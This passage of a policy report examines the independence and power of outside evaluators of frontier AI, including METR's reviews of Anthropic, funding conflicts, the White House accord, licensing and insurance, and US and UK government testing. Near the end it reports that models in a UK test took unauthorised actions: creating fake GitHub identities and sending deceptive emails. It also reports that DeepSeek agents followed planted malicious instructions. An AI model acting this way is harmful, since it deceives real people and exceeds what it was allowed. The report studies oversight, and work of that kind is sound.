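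METR could get the miscounted answer corrected. It expected Anthropic to fix the sentence and dropped the criticism from its updated review. It could also recommend a larger, more neutral survey, but it could not rerun the old one or make the verdict depend on better evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not do so.

### Less than a factor of two

The disagreement over the August risk report was about how close Anthropic had come to its threshold. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which Brinsa quotes, gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

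METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to reveal acceleration early, implied a factor of 1.97. That is only 1.5% below two, a difference far too small for anyone to measure. METR argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called the company's "early warning threshold". The disagreement was fairly limited. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

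Anthropic also had a substantive reason for not declaring the threshold met. Its policy counts a doubling only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, although it believed AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. But readers needed to know how close the estimate was to the threshold to see how much depended on this question about causes.

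METR had more room to disagree than in May. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but it let METR publish the figure of 1.97. However, the public had already had the risk report for almost 12 weeks when METR's review appeared on 5 November. A lot can change in that time at a company where AI may be doubling the pace of progress.

### A threshold met by expectation

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had changed its account in each version of the filing:

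| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this, because the doubling counts if the company will "observe or expect" it. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two judgments are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, while the later one covered the direction of the company's research.

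Cotra (2026) had read the public evidence differently, arguing on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra was again writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted version of METR's wider assessment.

Anthropic has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores measure a model's performance only after its developers have done the research behind it. If Anthropic waited for several models to confirm that progress had doubled, it might put the necessary safeguards in place too late. The argument is stronger because Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration.

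Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to be cautious. It was preparing to sell about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, and investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. A safety report does not usually expose a company to the same risk of being sued. A company may score the same evidence differently depending on who will read the result and what they can do about it, though this does not make the November verdict wrong.

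Under its policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic says its risk reports will describe this work and that at least one "disinterested external party" will review them. It does not promise to follow the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry unless other developers do too. After the announcement, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

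METR may have influenced the decision, since it had just published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But Anthropic did not need METR's agreement, either to declare the threshold met or to wait. Outsiders could not properly check the forecasts, because Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. In the filing, the company did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. If it published even a rough range and a date, outsiders could later compare the forecast with what happened.

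## Who selects, pays and can dismiss outside evaluators

Anthropic did not need METR's agreement because it had kept the final verdict for itself. A developer could instead sign a contract that let an outside evaluator choose the tests, design them, publish the evidence and deliver a binding verdict. The developer would formally have given up all four powers, but it could still influence the result by choosing the evaluator, setting the contract terms, paying the evaluator and deciding whether to invite it back.

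The choice of evaluator can matter a lot even if every candidate is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five competent evaluators independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer picks one at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If the developer can predict which evaluators would miss the danger, the model passes whenever there is at least one, which is about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). No developer can predict that well, but a developer can make an informed guess because evaluators publish their methods and past findings. It could also start with all five and let only those with favourable early results finish.

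Private evaluators can rarely test an unreleased model unless its developer has chosen them. Gray Swan and others test released models without an invitation. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors they select.

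### Contract terms and renewal

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that a contract between a developer and an evaluator cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protections. Its security measures include company-managed devices, activity logs, staff vetting, and limits on taking copies off site. These precautions make sense for an unreleased model, but the developer could also use the activity logs to see which leads the evaluator is following.

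A loosely worded clause allowing a developer to revoke an evaluator's access after a security breach could also allow it to do so when the evaluator finds something embarrassing. The paper warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. A contract could reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for revocation and requiring the developer to announce publicly when it has used one.

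Evaluators also need to know how long their access will last. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written, multi-year terms that cover renewal. It examined Kenya's part in a joint exercise to test AI agents and found no public record of how long Kenya's access lasted or on what terms it could continue. Commercial arrangements can be very short. Transluce had six weeks and Apollo had four months at OpenAI, which gives both a reason to want another invitation.

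*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, because people who work with the same company repeatedly may become too familiar with it. A developer could rotate evaluators and still offer multi-year access by giving each one a single long term with no renewal. The evaluator would have time to learn the company's systems and no next contract with the company to protect. But it would probably still want work from the few other developers.

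### METR's terms with four companies

METR has been unusually open about how its need for access affected its work. In early 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

The companies had no editorial control over METR's report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

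Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and dropped out.

METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced several of its choices:

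- It offered the silent exit.
- It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text, because METR flagged only what it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

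METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR describes cutting unflattering claims that are weakly supported. Any careful editor would cut weak claims, but if criticism has to meet a higher standard than praise, the report will be somewhat too favourable even if every sentence is true. Leaving out comparisons also makes it harder for readers to see which company is taking the greatest risks. However, stricter terms might have kept some of the four companies from joining.

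Evaluators who criticize a developer do not always lose their access. In the same month, METR published its critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research, and later that year Anthropic let METR's staff into the company for a much deeper assessment. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is only one developer, and nobody can count the critical findings that evaluators elsewhere decided not to publish.

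### Donations, free tokens and fees

METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering.

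If a company stopped giving METR free tokens, METR's costs would rise. METR could ask its donors to cover the cost of using public models, but donors cannot provide access to unreleased ones. Developers therefore probably have more influence over METR by controlling access to unreleased models than by supplying free tokens.

Refusing payment can also keep an evaluator small. METR told donors in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it could make good use of about $15 million in 2026, or about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The sums cover different work, but they suggest how much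 more a developer can spend than METR sought from donors.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership with Anthropic. It will test and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, so the evaluators will be assessing the company that pays them. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and it deserves some credit for admitting this, but nobody has set up such a fund yet.

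Accenture is large enough to survive without any one client's fees. Its wider business may be more of a problem, because Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

Donations can also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support many evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures".

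The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it does not show that donors changed any finding. It is also unclear which results donors would favor. Bak-Coleman traces much of the money to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and to charities concerned with existential risk from AI. Donors with those concerns might welcome an alarming result more than a reassuring one.

### Standards for independence

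AEF-1 is a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and people who work for evaluators wrote much of it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, as lead author, and its co-authors include staff of METR and SecureBio. These authors know the practical problems well but also have an interest in rules their own organisations can meet.

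The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026 with an open letter on embedded evaluators, signed by more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks developers to give evaluators access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees and let them speak directly to the board. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' information. It also asks that evaluators be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding even if their conclusions are unflattering.

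Anthropic published its own criteria in October, which include expertise as well as independence. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. The four sets of rules deal with money and ownership differently:

| Source of the rules | Money | Ownership and other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's criteria | Evaluator should not depend financially on the company | Evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it operationally |
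| METR's own rules | No payment from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees; free tokens allowed | METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| AEF-1 | Developer must not control the evaluator financially | Developer must not control the evaluator's organisation; evaluator discloses potential conflicts |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | No reward that depends on the findings | Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it |

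The letter appeared on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. If Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic, the partnership breaks the letter's rule, though it could still pass Anthropic's own test of financial dependence.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out a gap in the AEF-1 checklist. Its question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor does not cover someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

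Two METR evaluations involved people with ties to a company being evaluated. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. METR announced this background when it hired Cunningham, but according to Bak-Coleman the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention it.

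Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding. But a possible job offer is a more serious conflict than a past job, because the evaluator's conclusions might affect whether the offer comes. METR's own policy is stricter than the AEF-1 question. METR asks its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if the full details of a conflict were published. Many reasonable outsiders probably would if they learned that an evaluator had held job talks during the work.

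An evaluator with ties to a developer's competitor might be too harsh on the developer rather than too lenient. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under a stricter rule that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for their medical guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

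The Forum could fix the employment question by extending it to recent jobs and pending offers. Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access is harder to address, because almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back and disclosing this would tell readers very little. METR completed an AEF-1 checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* and still felt it had to protect its relationships with the companies it was assessing.

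### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, on 29 September 2026. In it, the six companies promised the US government that they would hire outside evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

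The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
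| An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord leaves the companies a great deal of freedom over the external auditor.

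The auditor must be independent and external. Mascellino doesn't report any further definition of independence, any required expertise, or any limit on payment or other business dealings. Each company hires its own auditor, and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions any restriction on dismissing one.

The auditor assesses whether the company's internal controls are working. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways. Checking a company's controls is different from testing its models or judging whether its overall risk is acceptable. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House's December statement describes the job more loosely, as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety".

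The auditor reports to the board committee. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings, and none of the dates Stan lists is for publication.

**When the work must finish.** The companies have set no date. They have agreed only when they will hire the auditor.

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has little relevant expertise, and the public might never see any findings. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, so the companies under audit will help write those standards.

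Under the accord, the auditor reports to independent directors, which makes the auditor harder for executives to ignore, and the board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the signing, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The committee could give the findings that weight if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

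Apollo also suggests building each assessment around the developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This would help with the lack of standards, because auditors could start from claims the company has already made.

### Licensed verifiers

Several legislatures have considered a stronger arrangement, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who likens a similar arrangement to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

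Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their standards. By autumn 2026, lawmakers had tried the idea in several forms:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. These would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.
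- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. It failed this session.
- Connecticut enacted a pilot under which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.
- Virginia told a state commission to study the idea.

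AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these schemes. A strict verifier could then lose clients to a more lenient one with the same licence. Competition might improve technical standards, as supporters hope, but it might equally reward verifiers for asking fewer difficult questions.

The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five in its comments on a proposed federal framework. If five verifiers competed for five developers, each would have one client on average, and losing it could put the verifier out of business. The institute suggested that at this scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

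Licensing gives the government some influence over verifiers, because one that could lose its licence for careless work has a reason to be strict. But this holds only if the government checks the work, which requires officials with much of the expertise that supporters of licensing want to leave to private firms.

The government could address AI Frontiers' objection more directly by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying it from a common fund. Researchers have tested this arrangement with auditors in another industry. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would handle both accreditation and funding. Verifiers could still compete for assignments, but they would have to impress the clearinghouse instead of the developers. The clearinghouse would need protection from lobbying. Its funding would most likely have to come from a compulsory levy on developers,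 because they could stop making voluntary contributions after an unwelcome verdict.

### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. If a model caused harm for which its developer was legally responsible, the insurer would have to pay. Before issuing a policy, the insurer would want to know how risky the model was, and it could inspect the developer or hire its own evaluators. It could then charge a risky developer more or refuse to insure it.

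If evaluators worked for insurers instead of developers, an insurer might have to pay for damage from a danger its evaluator overlooked. A verifier hired by the developer may overlook a danger and still keep its client. The developer would also have trouble dismissing an insurer's evaluator, although it could look for another insurer.

Insurance would probably work best for fairly common, moderate losses, such as damage from faulty coding agents, because insurers would soon learn which developers cost them money. The severe harms that frontier evaluations are meant to prevent are much harder to insure. Insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so they would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else. A lenient insurer could also collect premiums for years before a disaster exposed its mistake.

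Limits on cover also weaken an insurer's incentive to fund better tests. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. The insurer would have little financial reason to spend $5 million on better tests, even if they would remove most of the danger. Lawmakers could demand a much higher limit, but insurers might not have enough capital to offer it. If the government promised to cover damage above the limit, the insurer would again have little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

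Insurance also depends on liability law. An insurer pays nothing if the courts do not hold the developer responsible, so a law like SB 813, which rewards certification with protection from lawsuits, would make insurers less careful. Lawmakers who wanted to combine licensed verifiers with insurance would have to keep developers liable for severe harm even after a verifier approved their models.

Insurers would probably also recruit from the same small group of experts. Rajiv Dattani, who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is also a METR board member, according to Bak-Coleman. Such people have the expertise in judging AI risks that insurers badly need. But insurers would have their own commercial reasons to keep what they learned confidential, and the public might see little more than whether a developer had obtained cover.

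## Government testing agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, so they can't lose a client by reporting bad results. They may also have classified intelligence about how attackers work. But testers in both the United States and the United Kingdom need developers to provide unreleased models, and the main American testers have stopped publishing their findings.

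### Agreements with the American centre

The main federal testers work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in early 2026, but by October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the centre in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

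The agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which makes a low score much more informative. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings, where testers can use information that a private evaluator would never see.

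NIST's announcement doesn't specify a minimum testing time or any rule on publishing results, and it describes the improvements developers make after testing as voluntary. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

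In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Senator Budd wrote to ask about these reports the same month (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). A developer can now truthfully tell customers that the government tested its model, but customers have no published report to check whether the testers were worried.

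### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
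2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the government's 30-day period comes before trusted partners get access to the model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If the partners had a model for two weeks before its public launch, the government could have it as early as 44 days before the launch. The order sets only a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply.

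Thirty days may be too short to test a dangerous model and fix its weaknesses. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The center notes that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and that even agreed fixes take time. Under the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 plan, a model that raised concerns at each stage would need two to four weeks of testing before the slowest methods began, and those can take several more weeks.

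The order's benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would not qualify, although the centre at NIST could still test it under its own agreements. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST has only a consulting role.

The director of the NSA decides on the threshold after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as also letting the director decide which models meet it. The wording is ambiguous, but if that reading is right, nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors, while the agencies still make the final decision.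 These centres don't take money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on government sponsors, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

### The framework that companies saw

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies could review a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director the next day. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among those invited, and Nvidia and Microsoft also attended. One report put the number of companies taking part above ten, but a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that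 only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with that meeting:

| Question | What the order or press reports reveal | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | State-of-the-art models with private weights that present national security risks | How officials define "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" |
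| Which risks? | Hacking ability | The threshold, and whether other risks count |
| When? | Up to 30 days, with models as close to launch-ready as possible | Any minimum period |
| Who tests? | Officials from several agencies | Who decides if they disagree |
| Who gets early access? | Trusted partners | The list, and the criteria for joining it |

Testing a nearly finished model shows testers roughly what the public will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and doesn't address harm the model might do inside the company during development. Nolan relays a report that the framework would require developers to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit their own employees' use. If so, the government would gain some control over internal deployment, though only during the review.

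The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry the US government. This spares open-weight developers some work, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the largest companies, because they have read the rules while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A company that knows what the testers look for can prepare months ahead.

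### How voluntary is it?

Developers are formally free to refuse to take part. The order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licensing or approval scheme. The Congressional Research Service noted that the review will miss dangerous models if major developers do not participate.

Refusing government testing may be riskier than it appears. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved customers one by one. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高 [Gao], 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both cases and cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national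 security risk.

Both cases predate the framework, but a developer deciding whether to submit its next model will remember them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That may go too far, because nobody outside the process knows whether the government has ever used the arrangement to hold back a model, though the government clearly has other ways to do so.

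### Trying to obtain the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, its participants, its legal basis and the terms of taking part. It received no useful reply and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the request was urgent because new models were already going through the review.

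Two weeks later, the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they were almost entirely redacted and revealed little except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had been part of the conversation. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

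The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and foreign intelligence services might learn from a precise threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. The case is much weaker for withholding the list of participating companies, the legal basis, or the rule for settling a disagreement between testers and a developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stronger federal rules, objected to the secrecy in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

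### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

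The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report to it informally. Its account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre had no permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

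Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

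Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. The centre stopped publishing months before these reports about whom its staff answer to, so the new arrangement can't explain why it stopped. But this history shows that a tester can be independent of developers but not of politicians. OpenAI cannot dismiss the centre's director or cut its budget, while the administration can remove the director and decide what the centre publishes. No president can fire METR's staff, but METR depends on developers for access.

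Political pressure is also harder for readers to correct for. A developer nearly always wants its model to look safe, so a sceptical reader can treat its favourable results with some caution and its unfavourable ones as fairly reliable. A government might want an ally's model to look safe, a critic's model to look dangerous, or American models to look better than Chinese ones. If such pressure could affect the results, readers would have reason to doubt the unfavourable ones too. Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), accuses the administration of already retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology.

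Moving the testers closer to the White House could still make their work more useful, because officials who work beside the president's advisers can get a warning acted on quickly, while one from an isolated laboratory may achieve nothing. The centre could have both influence and independence if its director briefed the White House but had a fixed term and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation.

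### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, gets access to unreleased models by agreement with their developers. No British law allows it to demand access to a model. It can test released models without an agreement, and it uses publicly available systems to set baselines.

In 2024 the AI Security Institute published how it chose models to test. It focused on those likely to match or exceed the best existing systems, using training compute as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other kinds of dangerous models. It tested for a wider range of risks than Executive Order 14409 covers, including help with chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people's beliefs, and systems that act without human oversight. American developers who did not attend the August meeting have only unofficial descriptions of their own government's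 criteria.

The institute designs its own tests and runs them with Inspect, software it built and released for anyone to use. Other researchers can therefore examine the software even when the institute keeps the most sensitive tasks private. Developers still influence the tests through the time and access they give the institute.

Developers may also agree to fairly dangerous tests. In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours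 and were not separate incidents.

The institute published these findings even though they embarrassed both companies and raised questions about its own precautions, which is good evidence that it can publish unfavorable findings. Their publication doesn't show whether either developer had a right to remove details, or whether the institute agreed to keep other findings private.

The institute cannot block a release, so a developer that disagrees with its findings can release the model anyway, though the institute might make the disagreement public. In 2024, the institute described its role as verifying developers' claims and acting as a "constructive partner" that helps them improve their safeguards.

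### The four powers in the two countries

| Power | US centre's agreements | US voluntary framework | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Shared | Shared: the government sets the threshold, the developer chooses whether to submit | Shared: the institute chooses the risks, the developer provides the model |
| Design | Probably delegated, except for model access | Delegated; tests classified | Delegated, except for model access |
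| Evidence | Shared with the government; terms of publication unclear | Shared with the government; terms secret | Shared; the institute publishes some results, but developers' rights over them are unclear |
| Scoring | Kept | Delegated on whether a model is covered; formally kept on whether to release it | Kept; the institute may publish its own findings |

In both countries, developers have delegated some of the four powers to governments under voluntary arrangements that they could in principle leave, and they have not clearly ceded any of them. In the United States, the June export controls make leaving less attractive, so developers may find it harder to take back design power under the framework than the word "delegated" implies.

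Secrecy matters most for the last two rows. The order provides for appropriate nondisclosure protection when developers hand over a model, but nobody outside the process knows whether that protection lets them stop the government from publishing a result. The administration's instruction to stop publishing has made this question less urgent, since even a developer that wanted the centre's findings published might not get its way. On scoring, the framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it covers what happens if the NSA considers a model too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees.

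The White House accord of September 2026 did not change these entries, because it concerned companies' own controls and the auditors they hire.

### Testing DeepSeek without permission

Governments can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. In September 2025, when CAISI still published its results, it released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

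The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. In simulations, CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents worked with. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models.

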